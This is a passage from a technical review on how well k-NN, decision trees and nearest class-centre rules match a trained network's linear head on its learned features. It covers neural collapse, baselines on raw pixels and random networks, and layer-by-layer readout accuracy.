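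Wan and colleagues do not report the depth or size of the two fitted trees, or the software used to build them, so readers can't tell how much different settings would have changed the result. There are still good reasons to expect a gap that grows with the number of classes.

A tree makes its decisions in sequence, so an example that takes a wrong branch is usually misclassified. A tree for C classes needs at least C − 1 splits, and if the classes are equally common, the average path has at least log₂ C tests. That is 3.3 tests for ten classes, 6.6 for a hundred and 7.6 for two hundred. If every test sent 98% of examples the right way, independently of the others, paths of those lengths would take about 94% of examples to the right leaf for ten classes, 87% for a hundred and 86% for two hundred. The network's head compares all the classes at once, so it doesn't have to rule out half of them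 on partial evidence.

CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet also have less training data per class, with 500 images compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the tree must choose its lower splits from 512 features and all their thresholds using perhaps a thousand images. The problem is worse for OC1, because a single oblique split in 512 dimensions can separate any 513 points in general position, however they are labelled. A split near the bottom of the tree can therefore separate the training images perfectly but generalise poorly to new ones. On CIFAR-10, a group with two whole classes has 10,000 images, which constrain the weights much more.

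This and the difficulty of searching for 512 good weights at every split probably explain much of OC1's drop to 15.63%. The features can't be the cause, because the linear head scores 64.13% on them and a large enough oblique tree could reproduce the head.

The tree in the last row needs a different explanation because it is not fitted to the images. It is the starting point for what Wan and colleagues call a neural-backed decision tree. They take the head's row of weights for each class and repeatedly merge the most similar rows, which arranges the classes in a hierarchy. Each group's weights are the average of its classes' rows. At every split, the tree takes the dot product of h(x) with each branch's weights and favours the branch with the higher score.

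Averaging can make the tree miss a class that the head gets right. Suppose the head scores a photograph of a cat as 9 for cat, 1 for dog, 6.5 for car and 5.5 for lorry, and ignore the constants b. The head predicts "cat", but the tree first compares the average for animals, 5, with the average for vehicles, 6, and takes the vehicle branch. A softer version of the tree converts the scores at each split to probabilities and multiplies them along each path, but it also gets this photograph wrong, with 53% for car and 27% for cat. With 200 classes, the averages near the top of the tree can cover dozens of classes, so one high score has little influence.

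Wan and colleagues correct this by training the network further, with an extra loss term for the tree's errors. The resulting neural-backed trees are about as accurate as ordinary networks, including on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This is useful for anyone who wants a network with a readable hierarchy of decisions, but the accuracy depends on changing the features to suit a hierarchy taken from the network's head. It shows that training can produce features that work with such a tree. The rows for frozen features show that features from ordinary training alone do not work well with the tree on a hundred or more classes.

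### Sparse oblique trees and feature masks

Better fitting closes much of the gap, at least for ten or sixteen classes. Hada and colleagues fitted sparse TAO trees on the convolutional features of VGG16, for photographs in 16 classes, and of LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán did the same for a LeNet5 trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing in ten classes. In all three cases the trees replaced several layers, so their input features came from somewhat before the penultimate layer.

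| Features | Tree | Splits | Tree's test error | Network's test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 16 classes | Sparse oblique | 19 | 7.90% | 6.79% |
| VGG16, 16 classes | CART | 690 | 21.2% | 6.79% |
| LeNet5, digits | Sparse oblique | 13 | 1.67% | 0.61% |
| LeNet-5, clothing | Sparse oblique | 11 | 11.7% | about 10.7% |
| LeNet-5, clothing | CART | 2,783 | 23.4% | about 10.7% |

The small oblique trees are far more accurate than the large axis-aligned ones. This could be due to the oblique splits or to TAO, which revises splits that CART would leave alone. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also used TAO to fit an axis-aligned tree, which had about 4,400 nodes and still misclassified 21.8% of the clothing. Better optimisation lowered the error by 1.6 points, and combining features in each split lowered it by another 10. CART's main problem on these features was that each split could use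 only one feature.

Hada and colleagues describe their trees' errors as very close to the networks'. That is fair for VGG16, where the tree makes about 253 mistakes on 3,200 test images and the network makes 217. But the description understates the gap on the digits, where the tree makes 167 mistakes on 10,000 images and the network makes 61. The tree is wrong almost three times as often there, even though the accuracies differ by only one point.

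The VGG16 tree uses 1,366 of the 8,192 features. An accurate tree might use different features from the network, so Hada and colleagues tested this by setting the other 83% to zero and passing the result to VGG16's remaining layers. The network still made practically the same predictions.

They also used the tree to change the network's predictions. VGG16's features are never negative, and the constants in the tree's splits are close to zero. A mask that zeroes every feature with a positive weight in a split keeps the weighted sum from being positive, so every image takes the same branch. By combining such masks along a path, they could direct all images to one leaf. When they applied the masks to the network instead, VGG16 assigned most images to the chosen class, for each of the 16 classes. Each mask depended on only about 200 features, or about 40 for the digits.

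These experiments are better evidence about the network than the tree's accuracy is, because they intervene on the network itself. They show that a small set of features is enough for its predictions. Hada and colleagues go further and suggest that the remaining 83% are practically redundant, but those features might duplicate the information in the small set. Running VGG16 on the other 6,826 features alone would help show whether they do.

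### Reporting size with accuracy

Mouton and Davel's results show that trees with similar accuracy can differ greatly in size. Their network had ten hidden layers, and a tree fitted on the third layer's features classified 97.47% of test digits correctly, almost as many as the tree for the last hidden layer. But the third-layer tree used 184 splits, while the last-layer tree used only nine because the classes were already nearly separated there.

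A very small tree can mislead too, if the accuracy is low. Srinivas and Sheet (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation of Convolutional Neural Networks through Feature Map Transformation*, fitted trees with five leaves on features from networks for medical images, and concluded that the trees performed as well as the networks. Their own figures don't support this:

| Images | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
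| Skin lesions | 78.5% | 68.1% |
| Retinal scans | 91.5% | 82.4% |
| Chest X-rays for pneumonia | 96.5% | 89.8% |

The skin dataset has seven classes, so a tree with five leaves can predict at most five of them. About two thirds of the images show ordinary moles, and a classifier that always predicted "mole" would score nearly as well as the tree.

The retinal scans show the limits of axis-aligned splits especially clearly. They have four classes, and the tree receives four numbers from the network's fully connected layer, which appear to be the class scores. The network picks the class with the largest score. An axis-aligned tree can compare each score only with a fixed threshold, not with another score, and with four splits it does nine points worse than the network.

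Random forests are at the other extreme. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees, each fitted on a different random sample of the examples, with a random selection of features considered at each split. *Neurosymbolic Learning With Random Forest* (Barnišin and Popelínský, 2025) fitted forests of 100 trees, each up to 20 levels deep, on features from GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network. With 10,000 training images and the 1,024 features just before the head, the forest scored 90.5% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 88.7% for the network. On handwritten letters it scored 93.5% against 91.7%, and on CIFAR-100 33.0% against 32.8%. These are the best scores from any stage of training, so they are probably slightly high for both the forest and the network.

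A forest isn't restricted in the way a single tree is, which may be why the forest matched the head on CIFAR-100 while the trees in Wan and colleagues' table fell far behind at a hundred classes. In the example with 512 weak features, a hundred trees can use different features and add up their evidence, much as a weighted sum would. With 10,000 images, they can also have hundreds of thousands of splits in total. The forest's parity therefore shows that the features contain usable information about the class, which the head's own accuracy had largely established, but it is weak evidence about single features. The network also gets two thirds of the CIFAR-100 images wrong, so the forest didn't have much accuracy to match.

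The number of splits alone is not enough to measure the size of an oblique tree. A ten-class tree with nine splits on 512 features can have 4,617 weights and constants, in which case it is hardly simpler than the linear head it replaces, which has 5,130. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán report the number of non-zero weights, which is more informative. Their clothing tree has 1,298, compared with 59,134 parameters in the layers it replaced.

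The inputs to a tree can also make it look simpler than it is. Chyung, Tsang and Liu (2019), in *Extracting Interpretable Concept-Based Decision Trees from CNNs*, fitted a tree of depth five that matched a ResNet-50's predictions on 91.34% of images in four classes. Its tests are easy to read. It classifies an image with a wheel as a car, and one with an eyebrow and no wheel as a person. But "wheel" is the output of a separate linear classifier, which Chyung and colleagues trained on thousands of labelled images, rather than a feature of the network. Each simple test is therefore an oblique split with many weights.

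Chyung and colleagues report the tree's score at a range of depths. The score rises quickly at first and is nearly flat beyond ten levels. Hada and colleagues give the error of their trees for a range of penalties on the weights. On VGG16, a tree with 19 splits and 1,366 features has a test error of 7.90%. Cutting it to 408 features and 15 splits, the fewest that can produce 16 classes, raises the error to 9.56%. Results like these show how much of the accuracy a very small tree can achieve and how much depends on adding splits.

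## Why training produces features that simple classifiers can read

Training tends to place features of one class close together because the same linear head has to classify all of them. This happens even though the usual loss has no term for the distance between examples.

### How cross-entropy moves the features

The usual loss is cross-entropy. If s_c is the head's score for class c, the softmax probability of that class is

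p_c = exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

and the loss for an example of class y is −log p_y, which is close to zero when the right class has a probability close to 1. Training repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For the feature vector h(x), that direction is

Σ p_c (w_y − w_c), summed over the wrong classes c.

If a photograph shows a cat and the network gives "dog" a probability of 30%, the step moves the photograph's features away from the dog row of the head's weights and towards the cat row. The features of every cat photograph move towards this same row. The cat row also moves towards them, because the head's own step adds a multiple of h(x) to w_y and subtracts smaller multiples from the other rows. The step cannot move one feature vector by itself, since the weights inside h affect all examples, but a large network has enough freedom to come close to doing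 so.

These steps continue after the training error, the share of training examples the network gets wrong, reaches zero. An example counts as correct when its own class has the highest score, but its loss is still positive. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, the right class's score minus the other's. Two correctly classified cats with margins of 1 and 5 have losses of 0.313 and 0.007. The push on each cat's features is proportional to 1 − p_y, so it is 40 times as strong for the first cat. If both margins were 3, the average loss would fall from 0.160 to 0.049. For the same average margin, unequal margins within a class give a higher loss, so training tends to even them out.

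Doubling all the scores also lowers the average loss, to 0.063, without changing any predictions. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) notes that the loss of a network with no training errors goes to zero if its scores keep growing. Training could therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits this growth, so further reductions in the loss come mainly from arranging the features better.

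Equal scores do not yet mean equal features. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the head ignored hundreds of random features, and k-NN failed because of them. A penalty on size removes such variation too. This is easiest to see in the unconstrained features model, a simplification that treats every feature vector as a free variable, as if the layers before the head could produce any output. For fixed W and b, each example of class y then has to minimise

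−log p_y + (λ/2)‖h‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This function depends on the example only through its class, and it is strictly convex in h, so it has exactly one minimum. The best feature vector is therefore the same for every cat. Random features that the head ignores would add to the penalty without lowering the loss.

The model leaves out the images and the layers that process them, and in practice weight decay penalises the weights inside h rather than the features. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the conclusion to two common kinds of deep network. However, ordinary training may not reach the optimal arrangement.

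Different classes spread out for a similar reason. Kothapalli reviews a proof that, if the vector of C class scores has length at most R, the loss is lowest when the right class scores R√((C − 1)/C) and every other class scores −R/√(C(C − 1)). For ten classes and R = 10, these scores are 9.49 and −1.05. Because the wrong classes all get the same score, every pair of classes is equally far apart.

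### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho gave the name neural collapse to the arrangement that they found in networks trained well past zero training error. Let μ_c be the mean feature vector of the training examples in class c, μ_G the mean over all classes, and m_c = μ_c − μ_G the centred class mean. Papyan and colleagues describe four tendencies, where the arrows refer to continued training:

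- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0. Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples. Each example's features approach its class mean.
- NC2, an evenly spaced simplex: ‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C − 1) for every pair of classes. The centred means have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where the columns of M are the centred means. Each row of the head becomes proportional to its class's centred mean.
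- NC4, the nearest class-centre rule: argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖. The head picks the class whose mean is closest.

With three classes, the class means in NC2 form an equilateral triangle, and with four, they form a regular tetrahedron. With ten, the angle between any two centred means is about 96 degrees, the widest that all pairs can have at once.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, STL-10 and ImageNet. They used three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). Most of the networks differed only in learning rate, the size of the training steps. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and family, they kept the network with the lowest final test error and tracked it through training. Training took 300 passes over the data for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets.

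Because Σ_W also shrinks if all the features get smaller, they measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between class means. This relative variation kept falling long after the training error had almost reached zero. To test NC4, they compared the head with the nearest class-centre rule on test images. The share of images on which the two disagreed fell towards zero as training went on.

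That agreement does not require high accuracy. The final VGG network for ImageNet classified only 50.12% of test images correctly, so the rule must have matched many of the head's mistakes. Collapse can continue while test accuracy falls. Between zero training error and the last pass, DenseNet's test accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%. Across all 21 networks, however, the median change was a gain of 0.35 points.

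### Why the head picks the nearest class mean

NC4 follows from parts of NC2 and NC3. Suppose that all centred means have the same length r, and that the head's rows are w_c = αm_c for some positive α. Take any feature vector h and write z = h − μ_G. Its squared distance to the mean of class c is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖z − m_c‖² = ‖z‖² − 2m_c · z + r².

Only the middle term differs between classes, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest m_c · z. The head's score for class c is

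w_c · h + b_c = αm_c · z + (αm_c · μ_G + b_c).

If the bracket is the same for every class, the class with the largest m_c · z also has the largest score, so the head and the rule always agree. Papyan and colleagues prove that the bracket is the same for every class when the head minimises squared error on collapsed features. If the features average zero, equal constants b_c are enough for the head and the rule to agree.

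The derivation requires the class means to have equal lengths, as in NC2. If the lengths differ, the squared distance contains ‖m_c‖² instead of r², and a head without constants to compensate favours classes with long means. The derivation does not use NC2's equal angles or NC1, and it applies to every point in feature space, including test images far from any class mean.

Agreement between the network's head and the nearest-class-mean rule (NC4) is poor evidence that the features have collapsed. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks and found that NC4 held whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, whether or not the other three parts of neural collapse did. They left NC4 out of their main analysis because they considered it redundant.

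### Why every readout works on collapsed points

When features have fully collapsed, the choice of readout hardly matters. Suppose the feature bank holds N examples of each class, all exactly at the class mean. For any new vector, the N closest stored vectors are the copies at the nearest mean. Except for ties, k-NN with any k up to N therefore gives the same answer as the nearest class-centre rule and, under the conditions above, the same answer as the head.

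k-NN does not need the collapse to be complete. Suppose every stored vector is within a distance ε of its class mean, and any two class means are at least D apart. If a test vector is within δ of its own class mean, then the stored vectors of its class are at most δ + ε away and all others are at least D − δ − ε away. Whenever δ + ε < D/2, k-NN is right for every k up to N. With D = 10 and ε = 1, the test vector can be almost 4 units from its class mean. This would account for the results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where one neighbour and a thousand gave practically the same accuracy.

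An axis-aligned tree can separate C collapsed classes with C − 1 splits, provided that no two class means coincide. Two different points differ in at least one feature, so a threshold between their values sends them down different branches. Suppose the first split sends a classes one way and C − a the other. If the claim holds for smaller numbers of classes, the two branches need a − 1 and C − a − 1 further splits, and the total is

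1 + (a − 1) + (C − a − 1) = C − 1.

A single class needs no splits, and a tree that separates C classes needs at least C − 1. Greedy growing reaches this minimum because all examples of a class have identical features and always take the same branch. Each split therefore separates some classes from others, and after C − 1 splits every leaf has one class. The tree that Mouton and Davel found for ten digits has this size, with nine splits.

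The tree classifies the collapsed training points perfectly, but it may not match the head on test points. If two class means are a distance D apart in 512 dimensions, they differ by only about D/23 in a typical single feature. A threshold halfway between them is about D/45 from each mean, while the head's boundary is D/2 away. CART does not favour features with wider gaps, because impurity depends only on which examples go to which side. If the C classes are equally common, every possible first split of the collapsed points has the same average Gini impurity, (C − 2)/C. The tree's test accuracy therefore depends on how far test features are from their class means, and on whether the class means differ greatly in a few features.

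When features have collapsed, then, parity between the head and k-NN is a consequence of minimising the training loss. It provides little evidence that the network has learned anything beyond the labels. Collapse can occur even when the labels are meaningless: Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, cite experiments in which it appeared in networks trained on random labels. k-NN and a tree would classify the training examples of such a network perfectly. On new examples, the network and both readouts would be at chance, so they would have equal accuracy there too. (Whether test features collapse along with training features is a separate matter, which belongs to overfitting.)

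### More classes than feature dimensions

A simplex with C corners needs C − 1 dimensions. On a flat sheet, for example, at most three points can all be the same distance apart. NC2 is therefore impossible when the number of classes exceeds p + 1, where p is the number of features. ImageNet's thousand classes exceed this limit for a ResNet-18, which has 512 features. Language models are far past it, since their classes are tens of thousands of words and word pieces.

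Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, describe the softmax code, which replaces the simplex when there are too few dimensions for one and both the features and the head's rows have length 1. The softmax code spreads points over a sphere to maximise the smallest distance between any one point and the convex hull of the rest, which is the set of all their weighted averages. When there are enough dimensions, the softmax code is the simplex.

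To test the idea, a ResNet-18 with its features cut to ten was trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Variation within classes still fell towards zero, and the rows of the final layer's weight matrix aligned with the class means. These rows approached a softmax code when the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, was small.

The readouts can still coincide in this arrangement. All class means have length 1 and match the head's rows, so the nearest mean has the largest score. The arguments for k-NN and the tree require only that the class means differ. But the means can be much closer together, which leaves less room for test features to deviate from them. The hundred vertices of a regular simplex on the unit sphere are all 1.42 apart, whereas a hundred points evenly spaced around a unit circle are 0.06 from their nearest neighbours.

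The distances between class means also become unequal, so it matters which class gets which position. In a simplex, "cat" is as far from "dog" as from "truck". Jiang and colleagues found that when there are too few dimensions for a simplex, similar classes usually take neighbouring positions, and that forcing a different assignment makes the network worse. The distances can then reflect similarities between classes that the labels do not encode.

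### What holds without collapse

However long the network trains and however many classes there are, the region of feature space that the head assigns to a class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* gives a short proof. Suppose the head assigns both h and h′ to class c. At a point th + (1 − t)h′ between them, every class's score is the same weighted average of its scores at the two ends. Class c scores highest at both ends, so it also scores highest in between. The regions of the nearest class-centre rule are convex too, because comparing distances to the centres is equivalent to comparing linear scores.

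To reach zero training error, h must therefore place each class in its own convex region. This rules out the XOR pattern. It also means the head classifies every class mean correctly, since the average of points in a convex region lies in that region.

k-NN and trees have no such restriction. A 1-NN region is a union of convex cells, one for each stored example, and a tree's region for a class is a union of boxes, one for each leaf. A tree with C − 1 splits and one leaf per class has a single box for each.

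But convex regions can be very long or wide, so convexity does not ensure that k-NN will work. The cats and dogs with many noisy features lie in two convex regions, and k-NN still gets half of them wrong. k-NN needs features closer to NC1, which training may not produce.

### Large models and short training

Papyan and colleagues trained convolutional networks for hundreds of passes with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Developers usually train large models for far fewer passes, often with a different optimiser, AdamW, and both differences affect collapse.

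Zhao and colleagues traced the optimiser's effect on neural collapse to weight decay. For any example, the cross-entropy gradients for the head's rows sum to zero, because the gradient for the correct class's row balances those for all the others. With SGD, weight decay therefore shrinks the sum of the rows towards zero, as NC2 and NC3 together require. Adam and AdamW rescale the step for each weight separately, so their steps need not sum to zero. Networks trained with Adam, which includes the decay in the step before rescaling, usually still collapsed. With AdamW, which applies the decay separately, the sum of the rows grew. The proofs cover only simplified versions of these optimisers, but experiments with small convolutional networks showed the same pattern.

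AdamW can produce features that suit k-NN very well without full neural collapse, so the headline result matters less for k-NN than it might seem. Zhao and colleagues also report, for each optimiser, the run with the best alignment between head and class means among those with over 99% training accuracy. Within-class variation measured 0.01 in AdamW's run, compared with 0.02 for SGD and 0.04 for Adam. Only AdamW's alignment was clearly worse, at 0.49 against 0.13 for SGD and 0.17 for Adam. Poor alignment does not directly affect k-NN, which does not use the head's weights.

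Short training is a greater obstacle. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) further trained two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT-Base for text, on four classification datasets. Variation within classes fell at first, then levelled off, and was still not approaching zero after more than three times the usual number of steps. For ResNet-50, however, they measured it on vectors of 100,352 numbers, the size of the whole grid of features before pooling. The head receives only 2,048 averages over that grid. Some of the remaining variation may disappear in the averaging, so the penultimate-layer features could be more collapsed than the measurements suggest.

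*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) varied the length of training. Small transformers were trained on 800 artificial inputs, each with an identity number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. The eight labels were combinations such as "red circle", and they did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star. After 30 passes, the features of the largest model still reflected shared colours and shapes. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened, and the features mostly reflected whether two inputs had the same label. This shift was greater in larger models. Collapse thus required both capacity and far more passes than any large language model makes over its training text.

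Measurements on real language models show features far from full collapse. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, examined the features one layer below the last in 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79–91% of the variance in the features in 13 of the models, and 69% in the other, which has an unusual geometry. Full collapse would bring this share to zero. During the training of the Pythia models, the share dropped to about 67% within the first thousand steps and later rose above 83%, while the loss kept falling.

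These features should not collapse, because contexts that share a possible next word can differ in their other likely next words. "She drank a cup of" and "the price of" can both precede "tea", but "coffee" is a likely alternative in the first context and "oil" in the second. If both contexts had the same features, the head would have to give "coffee" the same probability in both.

Abrahao's proof establishes something narrower. Take a category of two tokens, and let D be the variance of the features over all contexts that call for either one. Then

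D ≥ 16q̄(1 − q̄)I/R²,

where q̄ is the average probability of the first token, I is the information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R is an upper limit on the distance between their rows in the head. If the context matters, the two tokens cannot share a single point. But each token's contexts could still collapse to a point of their own, because the distance between the two points counts towards D. The proof therefore does not explain the 79–91%. Abrahao's measurements fit this reading: the spread between the mean features of different tokens in a category rose with I, while the variation within tokens showed no consistent relation to it.

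Because most of the feature variance is within classes, the nearest stored context may have a different next token even when training loss is low. If k-NN still matched the head on these features, that would be more informative than the same result for a collapsed image classifier.

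## What the same classifiers score on earlier layers, raw inputs and untrained networks

The argument from parity depends on k-NN or a tree doing worse without the learned features. Researchers can check this by fitting the same classifier on the raw inputs, on the output of a network with random weights, or on features from earlier layers of the trained network.

### Raw pixels

On an easy dataset, k-NN fitted on raw pixels can be almost as accurate as a neural network. The three benchmarks in the table have ten classes each, so random guessing would score 10%.

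| Dataset | k-NN on pixels | Tree on pixels | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.05% | 86.00% | 99.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85.4% | 79.8% | 92–94% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 33.86% | 30.46% | 93.13% |

These figures come from several studies, so small differences between them mean little. For MNIST, the k-NN score (k = 3) is from *Learning Discriminative Features using Encoder-Decoder type Deep Neural Nets* (2016), and the network's score is from *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016), which includes a small MNIST network as a side exercise. *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) provides the decision-tree scores for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the usual range for networks on Fashion-MNIST. The other Fashion-MNIST scores are from *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), and the other CIFAR-10 scores are from *CIFAR-10*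 (Abouelnaga, Ali and colleagues, 2016).

How much a small shortfall on the features tells us depends on how far k-NN on raw pixels trails the network. Suppose that k-NN scored 98.5% on the penultimate-layer features of the MNIST network, within 0.7 points of the network itself. Because k-NN on pixels is only 2.13 points behind, the features would have closed 68% of the gap. On CIFAR-10, where k-NN on pixels is 59 points behind, a shortfall of 0.7 points would mean that the features had closed 99% of it.

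The baseline also depends on which classifier is used. A tree on MNIST pixels is 13 points behind the network, so on digits, a tree that matches the network is better evidence than a k-NN classifier that does. Mouton and Davel found a tree with nine splits that scored 97.81%, far above trees with hundreds of leaves fitted on pixels. A k-NN classifier with the same score would have been less than a point above its pixel baseline.

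An ensemble needs a baseline that uses the same ensemble method. In *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data*, XGBoost scored 55.41% on CIFAR-10 without a neural network, 25 points more than the single tree. Comparing XGBoost on features with a single tree on pixels would therefore attribute much of the ensemble's gain to the features.

Tuning also affects k-NN's accuracy on raw pixels. When Abouelnaga and colleagues reduced the 3,072 pixel values to 30 principal components, accuracy rose from 33.86% to 41.78%. With 200 components it was 36.54%. They appear to have chosen the number of components by test accuracy, so 41.78% is slightly too high. Even so, a comparison that tunes k-NN on the features but not on the pixels would overstate the difference.

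### Untrained networks

If a network beats the pixel baseline, some of its advantage may come from its architecture, because convolution and pooling change how an image is represented even before any weights are trained. Fitting the same classifiers on features from a network with random weights shows how much the architecture contributes.

For k-NN, a random layer should change little. Let A be a matrix with m rows whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m. For two inputs x and x′, each entry of A(x − x′) has variance ‖x − x′‖²/m, and there are m entries, so on average

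‖Ax − Ax′‖² = ‖x − x′‖².

With 640 outputs, the squared distance is typically within about 6% of this average, so the nearest neighbours in the output are mostly the nearest neighbours in the input. This is only a rough guide, because real networks also apply non-linear functions between layers. But it fits an experiment in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions* (Seung, 2022), where a nearest-neighbour classifier did about as well on MNIST pixels as on the output of a random two-layer network, and better on the hidden layer of a trained one.

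To measure what training had changed, Seung also warped each digit very slightly, which leaves it the same digit, and separately moved its pixels a little towards a different image, usually of another digit. In each case, Seung divided the change in the representation by the change in the pixels. For raw pixels, this ratio is always 1. In the trained hidden layer, the ratio was smaller for the warp than for the move towards another image. This helps k-NN because variants of a digit end up closer together relative to other digits.

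Linear classifiers can gain much more from random features. In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) computed 3,072 features for each CIFAR image, as many as it has pixel values. Each feature was the single output of a separate untrained network. A linear classifier did better on these features than on the pixels for every architecture they tried, while a random linear projection gave no improvement. On ImageNet, the random features raised accuracy from 3.4% to 10.3%, which is still very poor.

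Random weights are sometimes enough for high accuracy on easy data. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports 99.4% on MNIST from a network with only its last layer trained, which is higher than the accuracy of the fully trained network in the table. MNIST accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of whether training has improved the features, even when it is well above the pixel baseline. For CIFAR-10, the paper cites earlier results of 53.2% and 74.8% with random weights, but suggests that those experiments trained more than the last layer.

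Random layers can also lower accuracy. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) set the first few layers of an ImageNet network to random values and trained the layers above them. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. But with three, the training loss did not converge, so the random features may still have contained information about the class that the upper layers failed to learn to use.

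Cohen and colleagues compared k-NN with the network throughout training. At the start, k-NN was more accurate for every architecture and dataset. This was mostly because the head's weights were still random, so the network's accuracy should have been near chance, while k-NN already had labelled examples to use.

At the start of training, k-NN had roughly the same accuracy on all three architectures, from the two-layer network to the deep Wide-ResNet. The Wide-ResNet's features became better for k-NN only as training went on, so its architecture alone doesn't explain the final accuracy. This is better evidence for learned features than the match at the end of training.

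### From layer to layer

Cohen and colleagues fitted k-NN on each layer of a trained network in turn and found that accuracy rose with depth. The depth at which k-NN did well depended on the dataset. In the Wide-ResNet, which has three groups of layers, this depth was in the second group for MNIST, in the third for CIFAR-10, and one unit later than for CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-100.

The rise probably overstates how much the layers improve the features. Before fitting k-NN, Cohen and colleagues averaged every feature over all positions in the image. Early layers describe small details, such as edges, and averaging discards their locations. Averaging the raw pixels of a digit in the same way would leave only its mean brightness. k-NN would do badly with that alone, although it scores 97% on the pixels themselves.

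Jia and colleagues found an even steeper rise. They fitted k-NN on the output of each of ResNet-50's five convolutional blocks, using their bird photographs, from a dataset of 200 species called CUB-200-2011:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN accuracy | 6.23% | 9.51% | 19.26% | 35.47% | 63.67% |

Nearly half of k-NN's final accuracy appears in the last block. The network was trained on ImageNet's labels, not the bird species, so the rise cannot come from fitting the labels that k-NN had to predict. But the maximum pooling that Jia and colleagues used discards position, and the vectors grow longer, from 64 numbers after the first block of a standard ResNet-50 to 2,048 after the last.

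Ho (2022), in *Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning*, avoided this problem by using each layer's output without pooling it. For every image, Ho found the nearest other image in the same dataset and checked whether the two labels matched. In LeNet5 on MNIST, the error generally fell from layer to layer, mostly in the final layers, and the early layers hardly changed as training continued. The error also fell mostly in the final layers of two deeper networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, on CIFAR-100.

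Although the error fell overall, in the ResNets it rose after many of the batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature. Rescaling can make k-NN less accurate without removing any information about the class.

The layer at which classes become separable can also be defined on the training set. Galanti and colleagues define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which the nearest class-centre rule misclassifies at most a share ε of the training examples. They found that effective depth increased as they replaced more of the labels with random ones, but hardly changed when they added layers beyond a certain number. Labels unrelated to the image take more layers to fit, just as CIFAR-100 takes more layers than MNIST.

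Accuracy rises towards the last layers because the network was trained to predict classes. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, examined a network trained instead to predict the activity of neurons in mice watching videos. The type of video pattern was easiest to classify from a middle stage, and accuracy dropped afterwards. The last features of such a network are used to predict neural activity, so a poor k-NN score on them would not show that the network had failed to separate the patterns.

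### Three readouts on the principal components of each block

Harlev, Stinis and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed comparison of readouts across layers in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*. They took the outputs of the first pooling layer and each of the eight residual blocks in a ResNet-18 with 92.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They standardised these features and replaced them with their first d principal components, from d = 1 up to the full size of the layer.

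On each set of components, they fitted k-NN with k = 10, the nearest class-centre rule, and a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM is a linear classifier that separates classes with a wide margin but allows some training examples to violate it.

Up to block 4, the readouts behaved differently:

- k-NN improved up to about 100 components and then became much less accurate.
- The nearest class-centre rule improved up to about the same point and then stayed level.
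- The SVM kept improving as components were added, and did best of the three on the full set of features.

The later components contain information about the class, since they improve the SVM, but they make k-NN worse because it cannot give less weight to the less useful ones. They affect the nearest class-centre rule less because averaging over thousands of images removes most of the random variation from the centres. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, k-NN also peaked at a small number of components, so the early blocks still resemble the input in this respect.

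From block 5 onwards, the three readouts were almost indistinguishable. Each reached the network's accuracy within the first ten components and stayed there. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of that accuracy, or about 83% of test images classified correctly, though they accounted for only 20–40% of the variance.

Harlev and colleagues conclude that the features have fully collapsed by block 5, with every image close to its class mean. The variance figures fit this, since ten evenly spaced class means span nine dimensions, and if each accounts for a ninth of the variance, two account for 22% and three for 33%. But the researchers did not directly measure the variation within classes, and three readouts can agree without full collapse.

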